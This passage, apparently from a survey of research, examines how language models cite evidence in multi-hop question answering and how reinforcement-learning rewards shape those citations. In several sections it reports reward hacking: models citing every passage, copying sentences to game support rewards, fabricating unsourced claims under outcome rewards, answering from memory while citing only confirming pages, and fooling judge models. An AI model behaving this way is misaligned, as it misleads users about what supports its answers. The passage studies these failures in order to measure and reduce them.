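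Wang and colleagues say that fine-grained citations degrade quality by 16% to 276%, but these percentages are gains from the smallest chunks to the best size. A score can't fall by more than 100%. The 276% comes from a set of conversational questions, where the score rose from 0.129 with the smallest chunks to 0.485 with the best size. Going from the best size to the smallest is a fall of 73%. The smallest chunks in that comparison had two sentences, not one. Other comparisons in the paper range from no gain to 338%.

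The metric also favours large chunks, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A chunk counts as relevant if any part of it supports the statement. A 16-sentence chunk with one useful sentence therefore has a precision of 1, while citing the same 16 sentences separately gives 1/16. They reply that a model able to pinpoint the evidence would have cited only the useful sentence.

Matching the amount of cited text doesn't remove the problem. In the group that cited 8 to 15 sentences, Llama-3.3-70B cited an average of 8.0 sentences per statement with eight-sentence chunks, so nearly all of these statements had a single citation. With one-sentence chunks it averaged 9.8, or about ten citations per statement. Citing so many sentences may be a sign that the model was already having difficulty with the statement. The penalty for small chunks is probably real, but smaller than the measured difference.

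The models wrote answers and citations together, so chunk size could have affected both. Moving from single sentences to the best chunk size for citations changed answer correctness by between −2.3% and +4.4%. Chunk size mainly affected how well the cited text supported the answers, and the experiment can't show whether the models used that text to write them.

Wang and colleagues checked 200 statements by hand and found that citations of four to eight sentences worked best. The usual argument for citing single sentences is that readers need to find the evidence quickly, but citations of one or two sentences often lacked the context needed to verify a claim. Citations of 16 or more sentences took too much reading. MuSiQue's passages average 82 words, probably about four sentences, so a whole passage is already close to a good size for a citation.

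For longer documents, a system could have the model cite a paragraph and then use a retriever to highlight the most relevant sentence inside it. The reader would know which sentence to check and could use the surrounding ones to see whom "he" or "she" refers to.

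## Training models to cite as well as answer

Training can change how a model cites by rewarding it for citing the right passages, whereas reranking passages or checking statements leaves the model itself unchanged. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with both answer and citation rewards. Their ablations help separate the effect of these rewards from simpler causes, such as the model learning the output format.

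### Reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward

In reinforcement learning, a model practises on questions, and a score called the reward determines which of its outputs become more likely. Nobody has to write example answers. Huang and colleagues use an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of outputs for the same question, seven in their case. If an output has reward R, and the group has mean reward μ and standard deviation σ, its advantage is

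A = (R − μ) / σ,

with a tiny constant added to σ to avoid dividing by zero. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. If all seven earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the question teaches the model nothing.

The reward is rule-based, meaning that a program calculates it from the reference answer and the gold labels:

R = 5 × (1 if the answer is exactly right, otherwise 0) + 5 × citation recall − 2 × number of wrong citations + format term.

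The format term is a bonus for using the required tags and headings. Outputs that break the format, run too long or contain non-English characters get a penalty instead, and a badly formatted output gets no reward for its answer or citations. The table shows the scores for some possible outputs for the Floris question, with two gold passages among 20. It leaves out the format term because Huang and colleagues don't give its size.

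| Output | Answer reward | Citation reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, both gold passages cited | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Right answer, both gold passages and one distractor cited | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Right answer, only the passage on Matilda cited | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Right answer, nothing cited | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong answer, both gold passages cited | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Right answer, all 20 passages cited | 5 | 5 − 36 = −31 | −26 |

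Without the penalty for wrong citations, the last output would earn 10, the same as the first. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this trick "citation hacking" and uses a similar penalty against it.

The reward also affects how sure a model should be before it cites a passage. With n gold passages, a correct citation adds 5/n and a wrong one costs 2. If the model thinks a passage is gold with probability q, citing it raises the expected reward only when

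q × 5/n > 2 × (1 − q), or q > 2n / (2n + 5).

That is 44% for two hops, 55% for three and 62% for four. The reward therefore discourages doubtful citations most on the longest chains, where the model has the most passages to cite. This may be one reason citation F1 fell so steeply on four-hop questions after training, though nobody has tested it. Dividing the penalty by n as well would make the reward discourage doubtful citations equally at every chain length.

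### Few distractors first, then many

A curriculum is a plan for how difficult the training examples are and when the model sees them. Huang and colleagues set the difficulty by the number of distractors. At the easiest level, a two-hop question comes with one distractor and longer questions come with none. At the hardest, every question comes with all its distractors. They compared three plans, each with about 5,000 training questions per dataset:

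- all distractors throughout;
- gradually more distractors;
- the easiest level for the first half of training, then the hardest.

The table shows the results on test questions with all their distractors.

| Training | HotpotQA answer F1 | HotpotQA citation F1 | MuSiQue answer F1 | MuSiQue citation F1 | 2WikiMultiHopQA answer F1 | 2WikiMultiHopQA citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.65 | 36.47 | 25.88 | 25.35 | 48.71 | 40.18 |
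| All distractors | 66.04 | 73.93 | 40.91 | 53.07 | 67.99 | 77.08 |
| Gradually more | 68.71 | 78.54 | 44.68 | 59.79 | 68.92 | 83.23 |
| Few, then all | 68.87 | 81.64 | 47.18 | 64.48 | 70.77 | 76.37 |

Training improved citations much more than answers. On HotpotQA, the best training schedule added 45 points to citation F1 and 8 to answer F1. Starting with few distractors and then switching directly to all of them worked best on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, but on 2WikiMultiHopQA, adding distractors gradually gave much better citations.

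Huang and colleagues think that easy examples teach the model how to cite before it has to search for the evidence. The reward fits this explanation, since at the easiest level a model that answers correctly and cites everything still earns 8 out of 10 on two-hop questions and the full 10 on longer ones. Their training curves also show the citation reward rising much faster under the two-stage plan.

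The order of the examples seems to matter less than having some easy ones. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the gradual plan on MuSiQue, the answer score barely changed, from 44.68 to 44.27, as did the citation score, from 59.79 to 60.35. They didn't shuffle the two-stage plan, so its order might still matter.

Some of the two-stage plan's advantage in citing came from faster learning. With 5,000 MuSiQue questions, it beat the all-distractor plan by 11.4 points of citation F1, but with about 20,000, the lead fell to 4.6 points. Over the same increase, its lead on answers grew from 6.3 points to 9.1.

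Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example outputs, can also produce good citations. Huang and colleagues generated eight responses to each question and trained on the correct ones. Training with all distractors present gave a citation F1 of 63.33 on MuSiQue, ten points above reinforcement learning with the same plan and close to the best result in the table. The two-stage plan scored only 38.41 with this method. Huang and colleagues attribute the low score to a shortage of good examples at the hardest level, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the all-distractor plan uses only examples from that level.

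Better citations didn't always come with right answers. On MuSiQue questions that the untrained model could not answer, the two-stage plan raised citation F1 from 19.25 to 58.47, but answer F1 rose only from 4.63 to 22.89. In many cases, the model must have found much of the evidence and still answered incorrectly. The reward allows for this, since a wrong answer with perfect citations earns 5.

### What the format reward does alone

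A model can gain points just by putting its answer and citations where the scoring program looks for them. To measure this effect, Huang and colleagues trained the model on MuSiQue with the format term as its only reward. The table shows the two-stage plan's results with the usual distractors and with only the gold passages.

| Rewards used | Answer F1, with distractors | Citation F1, with distractors | Answer F1, gold only | Citation F1, gold only |
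|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.88 | 25.35 | 41.16 | 58.16 |
| Format only | 41.30 | 42.21 | 57.95 | 57.18 |
| Format, answer and citations | 47.18 | 64.48 | 65.06 | 81.51 |

With distractors present, the format reward alone accounts for 15 of the 21 points gained on answers and 17 of the 39 gained on citations. The answer and citation rewards add about 6 points to answers and 22 to citations. Most of the improvement in answers therefore came without any reward for correctness, unlike most of the improvement in citations.

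The experiment removed the answer and citation rewards together, so it can't show which of them produced the 22 points. The citation reward seems the likely cause, and *MCite-RL* (2026), a study of questions about images and text, supports that guess. Its comparison model, trained without citation rewards, improved only slightly in citation precision and stopped improving early.

### Omitted citations and wrong ones

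In the gold-only test, every supplied passage is gold, so a model can't choose the wrong one. A low citation score must therefore come from missing citations or malformed ones, such as one with a misspelled title.

On HotpotQA, the untrained model scored only 63.26, less than the 66.7 it would have scored by citing only one of the two gold passages every time. It can have cited both passages correctly in at most 63% of its outputs, and in some it must have given no usable citation or added one that matched neither passage.

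The most likely explanation is that the untrained model left passages out. Malformed output probably isn't the main cause, since format training should then have helped, but on MuSiQue the gold-only citation score barely changed (58.16 before, 57.18 after). This evidence isn't conclusive, because the format reward checks tags and headings, not whether the titles are right.

| | HotpotQA citation F1 | MuSiQue citation F1 |
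|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with distractors | 36.47 | 25.35 |
| Untrained, gold only | 63.26 | 58.16 |
| Few distractors then all, with distractors | 81.64 | 64.48 |
| Few distractors then all, gold only | 93.13 | 81.51 |

Training reduced these omissions. On HotpotQA, the gold-only shortfall fell from 37 points to 7. On MuSiQue it fell from 42 to 18, so even the trained model often failed to cite gold passages when it was given no others. Adding distractors widened the trained model's shortfall on MuSiQue by another 17 points. Some of that increase may also come from omissions, since a model can more easily overlook a passage among 20 than among three.

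### Right answers with wrong reasons

Huang and colleagues' reward does not assess the reasoning between the passages and the answer. *CRAFT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what this can miss. A MuSiQue question asks for the average income in the home country of the creator of the television series *MacGruder and Loud*. The untrained model correctly identified the creator as Aaron Spelling, but then confused him with someone else and concluded that he was English. It still gave the correct answer, $59,039, which is the average income for the United States, but did not list the passage containing that figure as evidence.

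CRAFT trains a model to write a plan, a list of the passages it needs, its reasoning and an answer. The reward has four parts with equal weight: format, answer, overlap between the listed passages and the gold ones, and a score from a judge model. The judge checks whether

- the reasoning follows the plan;
- the reasoning cites only passages on the list;
- the answer follows from the reasoning;
- the cited passages support the claims.

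The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. "Passed" is the percentage of outputs that the judge found consistent overall. This percentage, which Liu and colleagues call faithfulness, measures consistency and support. It doesn't show what the model relied on.

| Training | MuSiQue exact match | MuSiQue passed | HotpotQA exact match | HotpotQA passed | 2WikiMultiHopQA exact match | 2WikiMultiHopQA passed |
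|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.83 | 58.47 | 56.47 | 83.30 | 57.87 | 76.92 |
| Without the judge's reward | 51.53 | 81.96 | 62.49 | 94.81 | 76.47 | 94.67 |
| All four rewards | 53.13 | 83.87 | 64.06 | 96.31 | 78.23 | 96.79 |

The judge's reward added only about 2 points on each measure. Nearly all of the gain came from rewards that a program can calculate from the labels. Running the judge also made training 23% slower.

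The same judge model helped to train CRAFT and then graded it. In a check of 500 MuSiQue outputs, the judge agreed with human annotators on 93% of verdicts, but it passed 23% of the outputs in which the annotators found claims that the cited passages did not support.

Some of the gains carried over to MultiHop-RAG, a dataset CRAFT had not trained on. The share of outputs that passed rose from 19% to 49%, so about half still failed even though the input included gold passages. Liu and colleagues don't report, for any dataset, how many right answers failed the judge's check, which would most directly measure right answers with wrong reasons.

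### When the reward covers only the answer

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, tested how this reward affects citations. Their model, also based on Qwen2.5-7B, answers medical exam questions. It searches clinical guidelines, a medical database and research abstracts, then summarizes the evidence with numbered citations and gives an answer.

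They first fine-tuned the model on example outputs, keeping only those with correct answers and supported claims. Starting from that model, they trained one version with an outcome reward and another with a reward that also covers whether claims are supported. A separate judge, GPT-5.5, counted a claim as fabricated if it had no citation or if none of its cited sources supported it.

| Training | Accuracy | Fabricated claims | Accuracy with another question's evidence | Accuracy with no evidence |
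|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.64 | 16.5% | 61.25 | 57.88 |
| Outcome reward | 74.56 | 31.8% | 69.38 | 67.75 |
| Outcome and support rewards | 75.12 | 4.7% | 58.50 | 54.63 |

The outcome reward raised accuracy by 5 points and nearly doubled the share of fabricated claims. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with its share of fabricated claims rising from 15.2% to 30.5%.

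One case involved a patient with diabetes and a previous heart attack. The version with the outcome reward looked up one guideline and correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. It then wrote, without a source, that drugs like empagliflozin had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial actually found a 14% reduction in those events, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The other version looked up the trial and reported the figure correctly. Both recommended the right treatment, so they would earn the same outcome reward.

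The last two columns show whether the models used what they retrieved. Chen and colleagues replaced the search results with results for an unrelated question, or with a note saying that the search had found nothing. They report that irrelevant results lowered the outcome-reward version's score by 5 points and the other version's by nearly 17. The exact drops are doubtful, because the tests with altered evidence used 800 questions, while the normal scores match the averages over the full test sets. But the last two columns can be compared with each other, and the outcome-reward version did much better without useful evidence. It had apparently learned to answer from memory and make little use of its searches.

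The better reward gives credit for a right answer only if an entailment model finds that every claim in the evidence summary has a supporting citation. It also scores citation support separately, and smaller terms favour relevant searches and discourage excessive ones. Removing only the condition on right answers raised fabrication from 4.7% to 12.8%, and removing the separate support score as well raised it to 28.5%. Under Huang and colleagues' reward, a right answer with no citations still earns half the maximum.

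This gate would need to change for multi-hop claims, because it checks each cited source separately. Neither gold passage alone supports "Floris's maternal grandfather was Henry I", so that claim would fail even with both citations. A model could avoid the problem by writing one claim for each hop, but it would have to leave the conclusion out of the evidence summary. Checking the cited passages together, as ALCE does, would be simpler.

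An outcome reward doesn't always make support worse. One version of CRAFT writes only its reasoning and an answer. Training it with only format and answer rewards raised its pass rate from 77% to 82% on MuSiQue and from 87% to 91% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and lowered it by less than a point on HotpotQA. The medical model could answer two-thirds of its questions without any evidence, so reading was less necessary, and it also had to find its own sources. The measures differ too, because the medical study counts an uncited claim as fabricated, while this version of CRAFT doesn't have to list its sources.

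### Gaming the reward

Rewarding a model for supported sentences can make its answers worse, because the easiest way to write a supported sentence is to copy one. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that a checking model found supported. On ASQA, the copied share of the text rose from 39% to 73%, and answers shrank from 74 words to 14. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, while the share of reference answers that appeared in the output fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

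Penalties for copying didn't solve this. With one such penalty, the model copied much less but declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. Pham and colleagues had more success with a reward that gives no credit for copied sentences or for sentences that add no information beyond the question.

They didn't study multi-hop questions, but copying could be especially harmful there. The model can copy the sentences about Floris's mother and Matilda's father, but no passage states who Floris's maternal grandfather was, so the model has to write the answer itself.

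In the version of CRAFT without a plan, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, learned to produce outputs that looked consistent without learning to answer the questions. The judge passed 91% of its MuSiQue outputs, more than the 82% it passed from the 7-billion-parameter model, but none of the small model's answers were exactly right.

Gold labels are harder to exploit because a model can't change which passages have them. But Huang and colleagues' reward still deducts 2 points for a useful citation that lacks a gold label. A model that answers from memory and then adds both gold citations gets the full 10 points, so this reward improves citation support without requiring faithfulness.

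### When a gold passage is missing

Because Huang and colleagues always supplied every gold passage, their training could teach a model to guess when a real search misses one. Suppose the retriever finds the passage on Matilda but not the one on Floris. A guess of "Henry I, Duke of Brabant" receives an answer reward of 5 if it is right and no penalty if it is wrong, while a reply that the evidence is incomplete receives no answer reward.

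Huang and colleagues suggest training the model to reply "unanswerable" when the passages are insufficient, and the second version of MuSiQue already has suitable examples. The reward would also have to credit a correct refusal, but not so much that the model refuses whenever a question is hard. *To Answer or to Abstain* adjusts its outcome reward during training to keep that balance.

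## Search agents that gather their own sources

A search agent is a model that does its own searching. It writes a query, reads the results, identifies what is still missing and repeats the process until it answers, sometimes after dozens of searches. Because it isn't given the gold passages, its citations can be incomplete for reasons that tests with fixed passages rule out.

### Three things that can happen to a gold page

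Suppose an agent correctly names Henry I as the grandfather of Floris de Voogd and cites the page on Floris's mother, Matilda, but not the page on Floris. It may never have found the page on Floris, or it may have read that page and left it out of the citations. It may also have learned who Floris's mother was from another page, such as a family tree of the counts of Holland, and cited that page instead.

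The table shows how three scores treat these cases. Evidence recall is the share of gold pages that the agent retrieved in its searches, whether or not the agent cited them.

| The page on Floris | Evidence recall | Citation recall (gold labels) | Do the cited pages support the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never found | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Found but not cited | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Replaced by another valid page | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

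The answer score is 1 in every row. Comparing the two recall scores shows whether the agent never found a page or found it and didn't cite it. But with gold labels alone, a valid replacement looks the same as a page the agent never found. To tell those apart, a person or a judge model has to read the cited pages, and judge models often overlook a missing link.

### Citations and accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus

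BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) keeps 830 of them and replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so that different agents search the same material. OpenAI's o3 model proposed web pages as evidence for each clue in a question, and student annotators checked that the pages together were enough to answer the question.

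Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, which correspond to gold passages in the usual sense. The paper uses "gold document" only for those that contain the final answer, an average of 2.9 per question. The table shows results, in percentages, with the better of two search methods tested on most models.

| Model | Accuracy | Evidence recall | Citation precision | Citation recall | Citation coverage |
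|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.1 | 79.0 | 83.4 | 62.3 | 98.0 |
| o3 | 63.5 | 73.2 | 91.8 | 56.2 | 78.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 42.9 | 52.6 | 60.8 | 38.2 | 76.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.8 | 47.3 | 52.4 | 39.9 | 90.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36.1 | 50.8 | 58.9 | 42.6 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.4 | 36.9 | 58.5 | 28.2 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0 | 40.2 | 51.5 | 35.1 | 89.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.7 | 35.3 | 64.9 | 41.5 | 59.4 |
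| Qwen3-32B | 10.4 | 7.8 | 20.0 | 6.6 | 90.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to have cited more of the evidence (41.5%) than it found (35.3%), probably because the citation averages include only answers with at least one citation. Coverage is probably the share of answers that have one. The results for o3 also fit this explanation, since its precision is higher than its coverage, which would be impossible if answers without citations counted as 0.

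Multiplying citation recall by coverage gives a rough estimate of the share of evidence documents cited across all questions. By this estimate, GPT-5 cited about 61% of the evidence documents, found but didn't cite 18%, and never found 21%. For o3, the figures are 44%, 29% and 27%. The citations from o3 were the most precise in the table, but it left more evidence uncited than GPT-5 did, largely because 22% of its answers cited nothing.

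An agent could find the right document but not cite it because it never saw the relevant part. Each search returned only the first 512 tokens of five documents, and the documents average more than 5,000 words. The figures also combine right and wrong answers, and Chen and colleagues don't report citation recall for the right ones alone.

Better search improved both answers and citations. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1% and its citation recall from 51.3% to 62.3% when a retriever that compares meanings replaced BM25. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when it received all the evidence documents, compared with 35.4% when it had to search, so finding the evidence was the main obstacle to a right answer. There are no citation scores for the test with all the evidence supplied, so it is unclear how much of the citation problem was also due to search.

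### Newer agents, with no citation scores

Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores on the same 830 questions in *CORE*. CORE is a harness, the software that runs an agent's searches and controls how much of each result the model receives. With it, GPT-5.4 answered 94.9% of the questions correctly and found 94.5% of the evidence documents. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, scored 87.1% and 83.2%. The gain over GPT-5 comes from better search software as well as better models.

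The study doesn't measure citations, and no comparable figures for citation precision or recall are known for models released in late 2026. If GPT-5.4 still cites incompletely on this benchmark, most of the documents it fails to cite would have to be ones it had already found.

Another of the study's tests shows that gold labels can work badly on a large collection. GPT-5.4 searched 553 million web documents to answer 57 of the questions. It answered 68.4% correctly but found only 20.4% of the documents marked as relevant. Vuong and colleagues explain that many documents state the same facts, so an agent can find enough evidence without finding them all. The labels list about 117 relevant documents per question. For a question with that many, an agent that cited five, enough to support every hop, would have a citation recall of about 4%.

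### Right answers without reading the sources

*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models' answer accuracy with what they read. Each of its 1,011 questions starts from one computer science paper, and the agent has to follow references to one or two gold papers that hold the answer. It then chooses among four options. If it uses up its limited budget before choosing, it gets the question wrong.

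Their "paper recall" is the share of questions on which the agent opened at least one section of every gold paper. They report it separately for questions with one or two gold papers, along with accuracy on the questions where the agent had read every gold paper. The last two columns of this table combine those results.

| Model | Accuracy | Paper recall | Right answers given without reading every gold paper |
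|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Pro | 89.1% | 82% | 12% |
| GPT-5.3 codex | 82.5% | 73% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 74% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 83% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 71% | 15% |
| GLM-5.1 | 69.6% | 73% | 16% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64.8% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 44.1% | 68% | 12% |

Seven of the 19 models had more correct answers than questions for which they had read all the gold papers. GPT-5.3 codex gave about a fifth of its correct answers without reading all the gold papers, so it couldn't have cited all of them from its own reading. Memory and guessing probably explain many of these answers. With no papers, GPT-5.3 codex scored 48.6%, and the commercial models' scores ranged from 49% to 73%.

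Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had nearly the same accuracy, but for different reasons. Opus read the gold papers more often, while Sonnet answered more accurately once it had read them.

Every model had lower paper recall when a question needed two papers. Opening a paper also doesn't guarantee that an agent reads the relevant evidence. On two-paper questions, GPT-5.4 opened both gold papers 64% of the time but opened the sections with the evidence only 45% of the time. The agents in this test choose an option without citing sources, so the results can show that an agent never read a source, but not whether it would have cited the sources it did read.

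### A reward for every link in the chain

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained search agents to give complete support for their answers without using gold pages. A language model first splits each training question into single-hop statements, with placeholders for the entities the agent has to find. The Floris question would become two statements, where E0 is the final answer:

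- E1 is the mother of Floris de Voogd.
- E0 is the father of E1.

A judge model then checks the agent's final response in three steps:

1. **Names.** A statement stays in only if the response names every hidden entity in it.
2. **Support.** The judge fills in those names and decides whether the cited pages, read together, support the statement.
3. **Connection.** A program links supported statements that share a hidden entity, and keeps only those with a path to the final answer.

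The score S is the fraction of the question's statements that pass all three steps. The last step stops an agent from earning credit for true facts about entities unrelated to its answer.

| Response to the Floris question | Named | Supported | Connected | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Matilda and Henry, cites both gold pages | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Names both, cites only the page on Matilda | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
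| Names both, cites only the page on Floris | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Names only Henry, cites both gold pages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A family tree that named Floris's mother would count just as much as the page on Floris, because the judge checks the content of the cited page. The agent also has to write out the chain, which a reader needs as much as the citations.

Because of the connection step, a missing page lowers the score more the closer it is to the answer. If the page next to the answer is missing from a four-hop chain, all four statements fail, because the other three no longer connect to the answer. If the page farthest from the answer is missing, only one statement fails. The score doesn't depend on which sentence a citation accompanies, and extra citations don't lower it, although the program reads at most 20 cited addresses.

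### Why only right answers earn the bonus

The agent makes several attempts at each question. Let O be 1 if an attempt's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let S(max) be the highest S among the attempts. The reward is

R = (1 − α) × O + α × O × S / S(max),

with α = 0.3 in the main experiments. A wrong answer earns 0 and a right one earns between 0.7 and 1, depending on its support. Because the bonus is relative, a right answer that supports half the statements earns the full 1 if no other attempt supports more. Attempts that break the format or run too long earn 0.

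The second O in the formula withholds the bonus from wrong answers. Early in training, many groups of attempts contain few right answers and many overlong attempts. If wrong answers could earn the bonus, a well-cited one would often score above its group's average, and GRPO, which this study also uses, would reinforce it.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with their smaller model. Its accuracy on BrowseComp was 13.3%, compared with 17.5% when only right answers earned the bonus and 14.1% before reinforcement learning. On a Chinese version of the benchmark it was 14.0%, compared with 24.7%.

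Huang and colleagues did reward citations on wrong answers, and their models still improved. The results may differ because they used gold labels, so even a model that answered wrongly earned credit only for citing passages that the right answer needs. Here the names come from the agent's own response, so an agent that names the wrong person can still earn credit for every clue that person fits.

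### The audit of correctly answered questions

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, first on 832 example searches and then by having them answer 2,234 synthetic questions. To see how training affected support, they took BrowseComp questions that all three versions of the larger agent had answered correctly and split each question into statements, 10.1 on average.

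| Average per question | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward only | Citation-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Statements with all entities named | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Named and supported | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Named, supported and connected | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

After training on right answers alone, the agent had fewer supported statements in its right answers than before, 4.0 instead of 4.5. The citation-aware reward raised the number to 5.2, still only about half of the statements. Every answer in the audit was right, so an accuracy score couldn't have shown how well the answers were supported.

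The agent trained on outcomes had statements fail at every step. On average, 2.6 statements left entities unnamed, 2.2 named the entities but lacked support, and 1.3 had support but no connection. Better citations alone would have fixed only part of the problem, because the written answer was also missing some links.

The comparison somewhat favours the citation-aware agent, since the audit measures what its reward trained it to do. The questions were also relatively easy. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many there were, but the untrained agent solved only 12.2% of BrowseComp at that context length, so there were at most about 154.

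One of their training questions shows how an agent can take a shortcut. The question starts with a charity that raises money for three health organizations, leads through a hospital, a stone-built city, a bus station and a highway to a scenic road, and asks who took over the road in the early 1970s. The agent trained on outcomes recognised the road as the Thousand Islands Parkway in Ontario and correctly answered "St. Lawrence Parks Commission". In its notes, the agent was unsure whether the city was Ottawa or St. Paul, and its final response left out everything before the highway. The citation-aware agent searched for about twice as many rounds, identified the city as Kingston, and also cited sources for the charity, the hospital and the bus station.

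Even the successful examples have gaps in their evidence. Another question describes a spy whose cover was blown in Asia "to a group of foreign officers". The citation-aware agent found a page describing how an old acquaintance recognised him in Shanghai, noted in its reasoning that this didn't quite match, and cited the page anyway. Its answer was right, and the paper presents the case as completely solved.

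### Effects on accuracy and the check of the judge

The citation-aware reward also made the agents more accurate. The table shows the larger agent's accuracy with a context of 128,000 tokens, twice the length used in reinforcement learning.

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
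| Outcome reward only | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| Citation-aware reward | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 |

Across these four benchmarks, the citation-aware agent beat the outcome-only agent by an average of 6.0 points. The advantage was 2.6 points at the shorter training length. For the smaller model, the advantages were 8.0 and 5.1 points.

At the shorter length, the outcome reward had raised the larger agent's BrowseComp accuracy from 12.2% to 16.0%. But with more room to search, the agent did worse than it had before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues think it had learned to stop once it had a plausible answer, which saves effort on easy questions but fails on harder ones. The number of searches during training fits this explanation. It kept falling under the outcome reward, but rose under the citation-aware reward after an initial drop.

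The connection step contributed to these gains. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, the smaller model's BrowseComp accuracy fell from 17.5% to 15.1%, and the agent learned to collect facts unrelated to its answer.

They checked the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, against human decisions on ten responses. Its decisions matched the human ones for 97.7% of 128 hidden entities and 95.1% of 164 statements. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small, and the agent wrote all ten responses before reinforcement learning. An agent trained against the judge may learn to write responses that the judge wrongly accepts, and the check doesn't cover those.

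### Counting hops and penalising spare citations

*To Answer or to Abstain* also uses a judge to reward citations, but starts from a list of the facts needed to answer each question. The judge counts how many of those facts the cited passages contain, which gives a coverage score between 0 and 1. It also assigns a penalty of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 based on how many citations are redundant or irrelevant.

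For each attempt at a question, the advantage is

A = 2 × W(outcome) + 3 × W(coverage) − 1 × W(redundancy),

where W standardises each score within the group of attempts, as GRPO normally does with the total reward. Coverage has the largest weight, larger than whether the answer is right, and wrong answers can earn it too. That is the arrangement that failed for Zhang and colleagues, although here the list of facts comes from the dataset and the agent can't earn credit for facts about the wrong entity.

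The redundancy penalty discourages unnecessary citations, which the citation-aware reward allows, but its scale is unclear for short answers. Suppose an agent cites the pages on Floris and Matilda, plus a third page that repeats who Matilda's father was. Under the judge's instructions, this could count as a "minor" problem because only one citation is redundant, or a "moderate" one because a third of the citations are.

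The outcome term deals with gold pages that the agent never finds. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, while the reward for declining to answer depends on how often an earlier version of the agent got that question right. In the best setting, the agent declined 19% of questions. The share of its attempted answers that were correct, which the paper calls "precision", rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. This is a different measure from citation precision. The paper's main results include no citation scores, so they don't show how well the citation reward worked.

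One example suggests how looking for a source can improve an answer. A search agent had to answer a MuSiQue question about what happened to the Curonians, a Baltic people, in the place where the mechanic Erich Zakowski was born. The agent learned that he was born in East Prussia and was about to answer that the Curonians had merged with other tribes. It then noticed that it had no source connecting them to East Prussia, so it searched for one and found a passage with the correct answer, that the Soviet Union had expelled the Curonians who stayed there.

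### Searching only to confirm

An agent can earn all of these citation rewards and still answer from memory, by searching only for pages that support the answer it already has. In *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this prior-driven reasoning and reward agents when search results influence their next steps.

After each search, their method takes the agent's next piece of reasoning and its next query, and calculates how likely the model was to write them with the search results visible and with the results masked. If a is that text, m its length in tokens, h everything before the results, and E the results, the score is

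s = (1/m) × [log Pr(a | h, E visible) − log Pr(a | h, E masked)].

A score near zero means the agent would probably have done the same thing without the results. The method resembles the removal test for faithfulness, except that the text stays in place and the model can't attend to it. It requires no judge or gold label. Guo and colleagues report that training with this score and an outcome reward made prior-driven reasoning less common.

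The score can still be high for an agent that searches only to confirm an answer it already has. Even if the agent had chosen Henry I before searching, it is much more likely to write "The page confirms that her father was Henry I" when the page is visible. The score covers the agent's reasoning and queries but not its citations, so an agent could use the page on Floris to choose its next search and still leave it out of the final answer.
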